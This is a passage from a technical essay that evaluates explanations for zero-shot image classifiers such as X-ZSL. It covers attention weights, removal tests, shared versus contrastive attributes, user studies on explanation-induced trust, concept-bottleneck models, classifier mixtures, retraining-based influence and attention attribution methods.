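Most classes have few neighbours, so one could delete each seen neighbour in turn and average the results instead of choosing one at random. Deleting the neighbour with the largest average contribution would also be useful. If that lowers accuracy more than deleting the neighbour with the most attention, X-ZSL should rank its evidence by contribution.

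A changed horse classifier might get more horses right only because it gives every image a higher "horse" score, so the test should measure both accuracy on horse images and how many cows and deer are now labeled "horse". The margin between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring incorrect class would show effects too small to change any labels.

Researchers can delete the edge in the attention layer alone or throughout the network. X-ZSL's explanations use weights from the attention layer, so deleting the edge there tests them most directly. But the zebra's word vector could still reach the horse through "equine" in the earlier layers. Deleting the zebra's connections everywhere would close that route, but it would also change other classifiers.

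AWA2 has only 10 unseen animal classes, so one or two unusual classes could decide the result. The ImageNet task, with roughly 1,500 unseen classes, would be much better, although many of those classes may have too few seen neighbours in a plain WordNet hierarchy to qualify.

If accuracy falls most without the top class and least without the bottom one, the Removal premise holds for that network. If removing the top class changes accuracy no more than removing a random neighbour, the top class may be dispensable, or another neighbour may supply nearly the same vector, as Donkey did for Zebra. Removing the top class and that neighbour together would distinguish these cases. Accuracy could also rise without the top class, which would mean that the class used to explain the predictions was making the classifier worse.

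## Whether shared attributes justify the transfer

The sentence that X-ZSL shows the user mostly describes what the horse and the zebra have in common: long legs, a tail, fur and living in groups. According to the Shared facts premise, facts like these make the transfer reasonable. X-ZSL looks them up after attention has picked the zebra, using sources that the classifier never received.

Such facts still have advantages over an attention weight. Anyone can check whether horses live in groups, but checking a weight of 0.6 requires the model, and understanding it requires some training. The facts can also expose an absurd transfer. If Goldfish had the highest weight for Horse, the generator would produce little beyond "both are animals", and a reader would rightly be suspicious.

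The facts in the explanation are true whatever the classifier does, so they don't show whether the transfer is good. When Zebra's vector made the horse classifier score an okapi above a horse in the earlier example, the explanation would have listed the same legs, tail and fur. A reader can catch a transfer that looks absurd, but not a bad transfer between two similar animals.

### A seen class picked at random

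A simple control is to keep the horse classifier unchanged and give the explanation generator a randomly chosen seen class. The table shows how much of the published zebra explanation would remain, based on general knowledge of the animals rather than the dataset's lists.

| Seen class | Which of the four attributes it shares with the horse | Closest shared category |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Long legs, tail, fur, living in groups | Equines |
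| Deer | Long legs, tail, fur, living in groups | Hoofed mammals |
| Moose | Long legs, tail, fur | Hoofed mammals |
| Hamster | Tail, fur | Mammals |
| Dolphin | Tail, living in groups | Mammals |

The generator's sentence for the deer lists exactly the same attributes as its sentence for the zebra, so the two animals differ only in the hierarchy. The generator can write a true sentence even for the hamster and the dolphin, and could lengthen it with other attributes that they share with the horse.

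The association rules that X-ZSL uses to find shared attributes do not prevent this. In the earlier invented example, the horse had 16 of the zebra's 20 attributes, which gave the rule a confidence of 80%. But the horse also had 32 of all 40 attributes, a base rate of 80%, so a random list of 20 would also share 16 attributes with the horse on average. Dividing the confidence by the base rate gives the lift. Here the lift is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, so the zebra's list is no closer to the horse's than expected by chance.

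Long attribute lists make the problem worse. If there are 85 attributes, as in AWA2, and each animal has 30, two animals with unrelated lists would share 30 × 30 / 85 ≈ 10.6 attributes on average, enough to fill all ten places in an explanation from the first version of X-ZSL. Real animals share more, because some attributes are very common. If a fraction pₖ of animals has attribute k, two random animals share about Σ pₖ² attributes. For example, if 20 of the attributes each occur in 80% of animals and the other 65 each occur in about 22%, the average animal still has 30, but a random pair shares about 16.

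Researchers could run this control with human raters by mixing real and random explanations without labelling them. The result would depend on how the random classes were drawn. ImNet-A, which Geng, Chen and colleagues (2021) describe in *Benchmarking Knowledge-driven Zero-shot Learning*, has 28 seen classes from 11 animal families, such as bees and foxes. If the families are of similar size, a random seen class will come from the wrong family about ten times in eleven, and few raters would accept a fox as evidence for a bee. A harder control would draw the random class from the right family. If raters still preferred the class selected by attention weight, the weights would have added information beyond family membership. However, each family has only two or three seen classes to draw from.

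### Facts that separate one class from another

Cochez advised Geng and colleagues to prefer discriminative attributes. This is good advice, but the right attributes depend on which other classes one has in mind.

| Question | A fact that helps | A fact that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Why use the zebra, and not the deer, as evidence for the horse? | Horses and zebras have one hoof on each foot, and deer have two | Long legs |
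| Why label this picture a horse and not a cow? | The animal has a mane and no horns | A tail |
| Why label it a horse and not a zebra? | The animal has no stripes | Anything that horses and zebras share |

The last row is awkward for X-ZSL. When "zebra" is an allowed answer, no attribute that the two animals share can be evidence against it. An explanation that uses only shared attributes leaves out the stripes a person would look at.

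Answers to questions of this form are contrastive explanations, which give the reason one thing happened rather than a particular alternative. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) take the view, from Miller's survey of the social sciences, that a good explanation should be contrastive. For X-ZSL, a contrastive generator would need the rival class as an input, which is easy to supply. The rival is the class with the second-highest score for the picture or, if the question is about the choice of evidence, the other seen neighbours.

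An experiment on a different kind of system suggests that contrast helps people even if they don't notice it. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave feedback to an AI agent and then saw explanations of how its behaviour had changed. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between explanations chosen to show a salient contrast (4.90) and explanations chosen at random (4.61). But the final agents scored highest in the group that saw the contrasts, and people in that group chose most often to rely on the trained agent.

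A discriminative fact describes animals, not the classifier. To treat it as a reason to trust the classifier, we would need to know that sharing discriminative attributes correlates with accurate predictions. Researchers could check, over many unseen classes, whether accuracy is higher when the unseen class and its evidence share more of these attributes. The flight-delay method in the 2019 abstract required a correlation of this kind. If the correlation held for animals, the single hoof would be some reason to trust the horse classifier, even if the classifier had never responded to hooves.

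### Whether people can tell

Human ratings would be stronger evidence if people could tell when an explanation matched the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested a similar ability in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They took step-by-step reasoning that two language models had written for simple maths problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and recorded whether the model then wrote a different next sentence. Eighty university graduates each answered 50 questions, choosing which of four sentences had changed the next one when deleted. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. Taking the most popular answer to each question raised accuracy only to 40%.

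One question shows why it is hard to pick the earlier sentence that mattered. The model was about to write that each sprint is 60 metres long, and the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Most readers would probably pick an earlier sentence that gave the distance, but the model didn't need it because the distance was also in the original problem. Accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3, so the overall figure may not carry over to other systems.

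X-ZSL's explanations have a closer parallel in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026). Five groups of about 25 high-school graduates judged whether DeepSeek-R1 had correctly answered hard science and maths problems. Half of its answers were wrong, and each group saw something different alongside them. After DeepSeek-R1 had answered, a second model wrote the arguments in the last two rows of the table, much as X-ZSL's generator adds its facts after the classifier has finished.

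| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found it helpful for understanding how the AI got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The model's own reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

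People found the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model wrote it. They found the answering model's own reasoning least helpful. That reasoning may not be faithful either, but it did contribute to the answer.

The effects on judgement are less certain. In the table, the model's own reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This doesn't fit Palod and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the 7-point drop in accepting them when people saw arguments on both sides is roughly one standard error. That drop is promising for contrastive explanation, but it needs a larger study.

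*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 320 people used AI predictions to help them judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. The study compared bare predictions with explanations that ranged from neutral to extremely persuasive, but did not test arguments for and against. Adding a written explanation made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not measurably change their accuracy.

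Explanations sometimes help people judge an AI's answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, an American law-school entrance test. With a language model's explanation, they agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% when they saw only the answer. The explanations likely helped because a reader can check an argument about a logic question against the question itself. Knowing that horses have tails doesn't let anyone check a horse classifier in this way.

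Satisfaction is an especially poor guide. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski and colleagues had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim an American state pension. One group received useful explanations, another received empty ones that added no information, and a third received none. People rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying, but those given useful ones made smaller errors on a later test. The same researchers had found this pattern with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). In that study, an empty explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", while a useful one named the two pieces that the move attacked. "Both are furry" is true and informative, but it is close to an empty explanation for choosing the zebra.

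Comparison may make people more critical. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to assess headlines from a language model, some with deliberately false explanations. People trusted the responses with false explanations as much as the others when they saw them one at a time, but put them lower when they ranked several side by side. Raters of X-ZSL's explanations might likewise judge them better if they saw the zebra and a random class together.

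Replacing the human raters with AI would not solve the problem. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that judge answers to questions about images. The models rejected wrong answers 12.7 percentage points less often when the answers came with an ordinary justification. The experiment by Pruthi and colleagues showed that attention displays can mislead people too.

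### Putting the attributes into the prediction

A more direct remedy is to make the attributes part of the classifier. *Adversarial Robustness in Zero-Shot Learning* (Peng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which the network first predicts how strongly each attribute is present in the picture, then chooses the class whose attribute list best matches those predictions. Adding an unseen class requires only its attribute list, and the attribute scores used in an explanation are the ones the classifier used.

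Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this to CLIP in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*. Their system, EZPC, multiplies CLIP's vectors for the picture and for each class name by a matrix A, whose columns stand for phrases such as "has feathers". This gives the picture a list of concept scores c(x) and each class k a list c(k). The class score is

s(k) = Σⱼ cⱼ(x) cⱼ(k)

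so each concept makes an exact contribution. The formula also yields a contrastive explanation, because the lead of class k over class l is

s(k) − s(l) = Σⱼ cⱼ(x) (cⱼ(k) − cⱼ(l))

With invented numbers for a picture of a horse:

| Concept | Picture | Horse | Cow | Contribution to the horse score | Contribution to horse's lead over cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furry | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
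| Long legs | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Mane | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Horns | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.08 |
| Total | | | | 2.08 | 0.79 |

Fur contributes most to the horse score but nothing to the decision between horse and cow. EZPC's published explanations list the ten concepts that contribute most to the predicted class's score, so a concept like fur could top the list. Ranking concepts by how much they contribute to the predicted class's lead over the runner-up would be a small change.

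EZPC, the interpretable version, is somewhat less accurate than CLIP. On the full set of 1,000 ImageNet classes, its harmonic mean was 48.1%, against 53.0% for CLIP, though the gap was about one point on three smaller datasets. The explanations are exact for EZPC's predictions, but they cannot explain CLIP's predictions where the two models differ.

The concept names are less reliable than the arithmetic. EZPC's top concepts for one picture of the sea included a hammock that wasn't there. For the cardinal, a red bird, they included "a pack of dholes", which are wild dogs. The formula suggests how a concept's name can fail to match what its score measures. The class scores depend on A only through the product AAᵀ, so replacing A with AQ, where Q is any rotation, changes the concept scores but none of the predictions. This is an inference from the formula, not a published result. One part of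 the training helps keep the names accurate by holding each column of A close to CLIP's vector for its phrase. When Ozdemir and colleagues gave 100 times more weight to the other part, which imitates CLIP's predictions, the harmonic mean on 100 ImageNet classes rose from 68.2% to 69.2%, but unrelated concepts appeared among the top ten.

A concept can also contribute to a prediction without correctly describing the image. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that retrieves a few phrases from a bank of about five million, rebuilds each image's vector from them, and predicts the class from the rebuilt vector. On bird photographs with human-annotated attributes, its concept accuracy was 60.5%, compared with 71.6% for a model trained on the annotations. When the system retrieves the wrong phrases, an explanation that lists them would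 still accurately report what the prediction was based on.

### Concepts written by language models

Annotating attributes by hand takes a lot of work, so some systems get them from a language model. *Interpretable Zero-shot Learning with Infinite Class Concepts* (Ye, Gowda and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly prompts a language model for short visual descriptions of each class, groups similar phrases, and keeps the groups that are both transferable and discriminative. It counts how often each group's phrases appear for each class and turns the counts into probabilities with a softmax. Transferability is the entropy of those probabilities, which is highest when the group's phrases are spread evenly over the classes. Discriminability is the k-th largest probability, which is high when at least k classes stand out.

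The four animals in their illustration are a fox, a giraffe, a zebra and a tiger. The next table applies their formulas to three concepts from the illustration, with k = 2 and a count of 1 if an animal has the concept and 0 if not. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two measures, with transferability rescaled to sum to one across the three concepts.

| Concept | Animals | Transferability | Discriminability | Combined score |
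|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furry | All four | 1.39 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Long neck | Giraffe, zebra | 1.28 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Horn | Giraffe | 1.27 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

"Long neck" is selected because it links a seen class to an unseen one and excludes the other two animals. This selection applies Cochez's advice numerically, and it changes the classifier as well as the explanation. On AWA2's unseen animals, adding the selected concepts to the human-annotated ones raised one classifier's accuracy from 69.6% to 76.6%, but a stronger classifier's only from 87.3% to 88.0%.

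The selection is also meant to remove non-visual concepts, such as "cunning behavior", which language models produce even when prompted for visual ones. But the formulas don't measure whether a concept is visible or true. If the language model described the fox and the tiger as cunning but not the other two, "cunning" would get the same score as "long neck". The image network would then learn to predict cunning from how foxes look, and an explanation could list cunning as something detected in a photograph. A false description would also pass the selection if the language model repeated it consistently, because the class lists come from counts of that model's own output.

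Better accuracy does not prove that the meaning of the concepts matters. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) replaced language-model descriptions in CLIP's prompts with random words or characters, and got comparable or better results across eleven benchmarks. *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?* (2024) gives "a food that is 34mfqr5" as an example of such a prompt for baklava, and addresses the problem by keeping only descriptions that distinguish a class from its closest rivals. Ye and colleagues' concept lists enter the classifier differently, so this result may not apply to them. A direct check would be to shuffle the language model's lists among the classes, leave the human annotations in place, and see whether the gain disappears.

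Even when the concepts matter, the link between them and the predicted class can be weak. Peng and colleagues devised small changes to an image that disrupt the predicted concepts without necessarily changing the predicted class. A classifier could still label a picture "horse" when it no longer detects the mane that its explanation had cited.

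## Other ways to find the seen classes that matter

Besides using attention weights, researchers can pick the evidence for an unseen classifier by building each prediction as an explicit sum over seen classes. They can also retrain a model without some of its classes, calculate gradients, or use removal tests to correct the attention weights.

These methods measure different things, so they support different readings of "zebra supports the prediction of horse" (ingredient, dependence or trust). None of them tests the persuasion reading.

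| Method | What it measures | Cost | Reading it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit mixture | Each seen class's exact share of a score | Almost none, but the system must work this way from the start | Ingredient |
| Retraining on random subsets of classes | Average change in accuracy when a class is in the training data | Hundreds or thousands of training runs | Dependence, and partly trust |
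| Gradient × input | Each input's approximate share of a score | One backward pass per score | Ingredient |
| Neuron importance | Which neurons and attributes matter to a class | A short optimisation for the unseen classes | Ingredient, for attributes only |
| Calibrated attention | Estimated effect of removing an input | Many removals once, then very little | Dependence, as an estimate |
| Analysis of attention scores | Why an input got its weight | Training a set of readable features for the model | None directly |

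### Explicit mixtures

ConSE is the method that did so badly on unseen animals once seen animals became possible answers. Norouzi, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings*, built it from an ordinary image classifier and a set of word vectors, with no further training. For a picture x, ConSE takes the T seen classes that the classifier rates most probable and averages the word vectors of their names:

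f(x) = (1/Z) Σₜ pₜ sₜ

Here pₜ is the probability of a seen class, sₜ is its word vector, and Z is the sum of the T probabilities. ConSE then predicts the unseen class whose word vector is closest in direction to f(x). In an example from Norouzi and colleagues, the classifier gives a picture a 60% probability of being a lion and 40% of being a tiger. The weighted average, f(x), lies between the two word vectors, probably near the vector for "liger", a hybrid of the two animals.

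All the word vectors have length one. Apart from a factor that is the same for every unseen class, the score of class u is therefore

score(u) = Σₜ pₜ (sₜ · sᵤ)

The sum consists of one term for each seen class. The next table adds invented similarities to the liger example, with the cougar as a competing class.

| Seen class | Probability | Similarity to liger | Similarity to cougar | Contribution to liger's score | Contribution to liger's lead over cougar |
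|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Tiger | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Total | | | | 0.74 | 0.18 |

The lion has the higher probability, but the tiger contributes twice as much to liger's lead over cougar. So even in ConSE, the evidence can't be ranked by the weights alone. The weights and the vectors together account for the whole result for each picture. If ConSE mistook a cow for a horse, its evidence would be whatever seen classes the classifier had found in the picture of the cow.

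This still doesn't explain why the image network scored the picture as 60% lion-like, or why "tiger" and "liger" have similar word vectors. The first question is the usual problem of explaining an image network, and the answer to the second depends on how Wikipedia uses the words.

The formula also explains why ConSE does so badly in the generalised setting. If the classifier gives "lion" a probability close to 1, f(x) is almost exactly the word vector for "lion", and no unseen class can be closer. Even when the only candidates were about 1,600 unseen ImageNet classes, ConSE got only 9.4% right. Wang and colleagues later got about twice that accuracy on a similar test, though with a better image network.

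COSTA, which Mensink, Gavves and Snoek published in 2014, mixes classifiers instead of word vectors:

ŵᵤ = Σₛ βᵤₛ wₛ, and therefore ŵᵤ · x = Σₛ βᵤₛ (wₛ · x)

Each term in COSTA is a fixed weight β times the score that a seen class's classifier gives the picture. The zebra classifier is trained on photographs of zebras, so the zebra's appearance contributes a known amount to the horse classifier. An attention weight on the word vector for "zebra" cannot show that the zebra's appearance contributed, or by how much.

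COSTA's weights come from how often two labels occur together. *Image-free Classifier Injection for Zero-Shot Classification* (2023), which used COSTA as a baseline, got its best results with normalised co-occurrence. But things that occur together need not look alike. If pictures of horses often also show saddles and fences, COSTA will build a horse classifier that responds to saddles and fences. The weights would be an exact record of which seen classes went into the classifier, and they would be a reason to distrust it on wild horses.

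A more recent method has the same structure, although its developers do not present it as an explanation. *CAST* fits a linear map from CLIP's text vectors to the weight vectors of the seen classes, using ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large entries). By the standard ridge formula, each unseen classifier is again a weighted sum of seen classifiers, with

βᵤₛ = zₛᵀ (ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹ zᵤ

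where z is a class's text vector, Z holds the text vectors of all the seen classes, and λ is the strength of the penalty. One could therefore print the exact share of every seen class without any attention layer. With 1,000 seen classes, however, the list would have up to 1,000 entries, some of them negative, and the largest few might account for little of the total. Someone would still have to decide where to cut it off.

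### Retraining without some of the classes

Deleting a term from a mixture doesn't show what would have happened if the model had never trained on zebras. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, measured this kind of dependence directly. (This is a different Jain from the one in Jain and Wallace.)

They trained 7,540 image networks, each on a random 500 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then reused each network for a new task, such as CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories including birds, frogs and horses. In the main experiments they kept the network fixed and trained only a new final layer on labelled pictures from the new task. The influence of a source class C on a target picture t is

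Infl[C → t] = E[ f(t; S) | C in S ] − E[ f(t; S) | C not in S ]

where S is the random set of source classes and f is the probability that the resulting model gives to the correct label. A positive influence means that models trained with class C did better on that picture, on average, than models trained without it.

Removing one class at a time would have been simpler, but ImageNet has over 100 breeds of dog, so losing a single breed would hardly matter. Random subsets avoid this problem, as the earlier example of Zebra and Donkey illustrates. Suppose accuracy on horses is 70% if the training data include either animal and 30% if they include neither. Leaving out only the zebra keeps accuracy at 70%. But if each animal is in the data half the time, average accuracy is 70% with the zebra and 50% without it, so the zebra's influence is 20 points, as is the donkey's.

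Many of the influential classes were unsurprising. "Tailed frog" and "sorrel horse" were among the most helpful for CIFAR-10, and "ostrich" was among the most helpful for its birds. Others would make odd explanations, such as "rapeseed", which helped with pictures that had similar yellow-green colours, whatever they showed. A helpful class could also cause errors. The models often misclassified one picture of a dog as a horse, and did so less often after Jain and colleagues removed "sorrel horse" from the training data.

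The researchers also tried choosing the source classes by hand, keeping only the WordNet parents and children of each target class. The table shows accuracy on four of the target datasets.

| Target dataset | All ImageNet classes | Without the most harmful classes | Only WordNet parents and children |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 83.6% | 75.5% |
| Pets (breeds of cat and dog) | 83.4% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
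| Birdsnap (species of bird) | 38.4% | 39.2% | 26.7% |
| Caltech-256 (varied objects) | 75.0% | 75.2% | 67.4% |

Removing harmful classes raised accuracy on ten of eleven datasets. Only the larger gains mean much, because several are about as small as the variation between runs and the figures use whichever number of removed classes worked best. The last column is more relevant here, since Cochez suspected that X-ZSL's evidence would mostly be the nearest class in the hierarchy. For three of these four datasets, the nearest classes were not enough. Part of the loss must come from having fewer training pictures, but an explanation that cites only closely related classes probably omits others that helped.

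These experiments trained the final layer on labelled target pictures, so they were not zero-shot. For an unseen class such as horse, the classifier would have to come from the class graph instead. To measure a seen class's influence, one would draw a random half of the seen classes, train the graph network to fit only their classifiers, predict the horse classifier and measure its accuracy on test pictures of horses. After many repetitions, the influence of zebra is the average accuracy when zebra was in the half drawn minus the average when it was not.

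The amount of computation depends on how much of the system is retrained without the zebra. If the image network is left unchanged, each run trains only the graph network, which needs no pictures. Suppose accuracy on horses varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 400 runs, the standard error of each class's estimated influence would be about 2 × 5 / √400 = 0.5 points, which is small enough to find the important classes among AWA2's 40.

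But zebras are also one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on which such image networks usually train. Removing them from that stage as well would require retraining the image network for every subset. Jain and colleagues needed about half an hour per network on one V100, an older graphics chip, which comes to 3,770 hours, or 157 days on a single chip. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists several approximations that take less compute, including influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training example without retraining.

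Influence on accuracy is also relevant to trust, because it shows whether the zebra class made the horse classifier better or worse. But measuring it requires labelled horse images. Without them, one can measure how much the zebra class changes the scores, but not whether the change is an improvement.

### Gradients

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone uses attention to rank inputs when saliency methods exist for that purpose. They observe that most research on attention as explanation tries to find the words that mattered most to a prediction, usually for a developer who cares about faithfulness. They see no argument for using attention to do this. A saliency method covers the whole calculation from input to output, while an attention weight belongs to a single step, where each vector may already mix information from several inputs.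 Attention doesn't save much computation or effort either, since a gradient takes one backward pass through the network and one line of code. They also find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

The choice of gradient method matters. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, how much the output changes when an input changes, from saliency, how much the input contributed to this particular output. The length of the gradient measures sensitivity, and the gradient multiplied by the input measures saliency.

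In the Serval example, with the attention weights held fixed, the gradient of the score with respect to a neighbour's transformed vector is the attention weight times the picture's features. For the picture (1, 1), this gives:

| Seen neighbour | Attention weight | Sensitivity | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.665 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Cheetah | 0.245 | 0.35 | 0.73 |
| Lion | 0.090 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

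Sensitivity gives the same ranking as attention. Gradient × input gives the contributions and ranks Cheetah first. In a network with several layers, one can calculate gradient × input for the input word vectors, so that it includes the zebra's path through "equine" and the zebra's effect on the attention weights. The result is then only approximate, because the network has non-linear functions.

Bastings and Filippova admit that some saliency methods give unreliable results, and that a flat list of word weights is an explanation only in a narrow sense. They also acknowledge that attention may be useful for other purposes, such as helping people finish a task faster. Gradient-based saliency has another limit with class graphs, because a gradient through the finished network does not reach the zebra photographs.

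*Choose Your Neuron* (Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2018) uses gradients to build the classifier for unseen classes rather than to explain it afterwards. It defines a neuron's importance to a class as the gradient of the class score with respect to the neuron's output, averaged over the positions in the picture. For a network trained on AWA2, the importance rankings were similar for two pictures of the same kind of animal (average correlation 0.82) and almost unrelated for different kinds (0.08).

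The system learns a linear map from the seen classes' attributes to these importances. For an unseen class, the map predicts which neurons should matter, and the system adjusts the new weight vector until they do. This requires passing pictures through the network, but random ImageNet pictures are enough.

A second map, from importances back to attributes, produces the explanation. Unlike X-ZSL's shared attributes, these attributes helped to make the classifier, but they don't single out a seen class. The map was fitted on all the seen animals, including the zebra, and the explanation doesn't show how much the zebra mattered.

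The method's accuracy varied a lot with the image network. Its best harmonic mean on AWA2 was 48.1%, compared with 38.2% for the better of two earlier methods using the same network. With another network it got 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for the better earlier method. The link between attributes and neurons is also loose. On held-out classes, the predicted importances had a rank correlation of only 0.2 to 0.5 with the real ones. An attribute in an explanation, such as a black wing, is therefore a rough guess at what the neurons respond to.

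### Attention calibrated against removal

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that estimates how much each part of a text influenced a language model's response. Attention weights take almost no extra computation but are unreliable, so AT2 corrects them using removal tests, which measure dependence but are slow on large models.

Their starting point is that some attention heads are more informative than others. In one example, the model answers a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attends to the three distances in the match report, while two others attend to words that seem to have nothing to do with the question. AT2 therefore gives each head h its own coefficient θ and scores passage i as

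τᵢ = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ(i)

where Aₕ(i) is the attention that head h gives the passage while the model writes its response. To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and removed a random half of the words 32 times from each. They then adjusted θ until the scores predicted how the probability of the response would change.

AT2 was tested on three small language models. One test removed the five highest-scoring parts of the text and measured how much the response's probability fell. The other removed random parts and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. AT2 did about as well as a method that fits new scores for each response by removing parts of the text many times. It consistently beat a plain average of the attention heads, which did quite poorly on one of the models, Phi-3.5-mini.

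AT2 also beat gradients, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the length of the gradient, which measures sensitivity. They did not test gradient × input, so the result doesn't necessarily count against Bastings and Filippova.

Learning the coefficients takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, explaining a response takes less than half the time of a single run, whereas direct removal needs at least 32 runs for similar accuracy. AT2 therefore requires less total computation than direct removal after about 2,000 explanations. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to images, using the attention of every head to predict the effect of blocking a region.

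The accuracy tests are partly circular. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that tests based on removal favour methods built on the same kind of removal, much as Di Mauro and colleagues found for graphs. AT2 learned to predict the effects of random removals, and one of its two tests uses random removals.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that attention misses interactions between inputs, and that it relates to all the likely next words, not just the one the model chooses. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both, which would make it hard to tell from attention why the answer was "cat" and not "dog".

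A more recent method shows that the parts of a text that influence a model can differ from the parts that would justify its answer. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model classifiers that give each possible answer a probability without generating text. Like AT2, Jevidence learns a coefficient for each head. It is trained on the effects of removing one sentence or similar unit at a time. It adds 2–7% to the classifier's running time, and direct removal is 33 to 36 times slower.

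Cheng and colleagues then compared both methods with evidence that people had marked for 3,279 questions. Although Jevidence was trained only to imitate removal effects, its top-ranked passage matched the marked evidence more often than direct removal's did on 20 of 24 models. This is partly because removing one of two sentences with the same information changes little.

Jevidence could also find the right passage when the model gave the wrong answer. This helps people check the answer, as Cheng and colleagues intend. But a passage that supports the correct answer is unlikely to be why the model gave an incorrect one. If a similar method picked the zebra as evidence for the horse, and people agreed, the horse classifier might still depend mostly on something else.

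Calibration would save little computation in a class graph, where deleting a neighbour takes only a small calculation. It might be more useful for estimating the effects of retraining, which take a lot of computation to measure. One could retrain without some of the seen classes, fit coefficients that predict the resulting changes from attention weights and vector lengths, and apply those coefficients to the other classes. This is a suggestion, not a published method.

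### Why a head attends where it does

Even a well-calibrated weight doesn't explain why the zebra received that weight. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) address this question for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from their employer, Anthropic. In one example, a text mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". Earlier work had shown that the model did so by attending to the first "Sally". Kamath and colleagues call this "not a useful explanation" because it leaves open why the model attended to that word and not another.

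Their method writes each token's vector as a sum of features, directions that stand for recognisable properties. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of two token vectors with a learned matrix M between them. If the attending token is Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ and the other token is Σⱼ bⱼvⱼ, the score is

Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ M vⱼ)

plus some terms for whatever the features fail to capture. Every pair of features thus contributes a number. For "Sally", the relevant heads seemed to combine a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers tested this by removing the aunt-or-uncle feature of "Sally" from the attention scores of those heads, about 3–10% of the total. The model then guessed common names for aunts instead.

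In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the heads attended to the option that carried a "correct answer" feature. Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace the source of that feature because their features did not capture parts of the vectors. The method also explains scores rather than weights. A weight depends on the scores of all the competing tokens, and finding out why those tokens scored lower still takes manual inspection.

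Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals between tokens that cause an attention head to attend. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space in which a head compares tokens into interpretable parts.

If a class graph used this kind of attention, one could ask whether Horse attends to Zebra because both word vectors contain something like "hoofed animal" or something like "often in children's books". The first would be a much better reason to trust the transfer. The original graph attention formula, which the first version of X-ZSL used, has no such pairs of features to find, because Horse and Zebra each add a separate number to the score.
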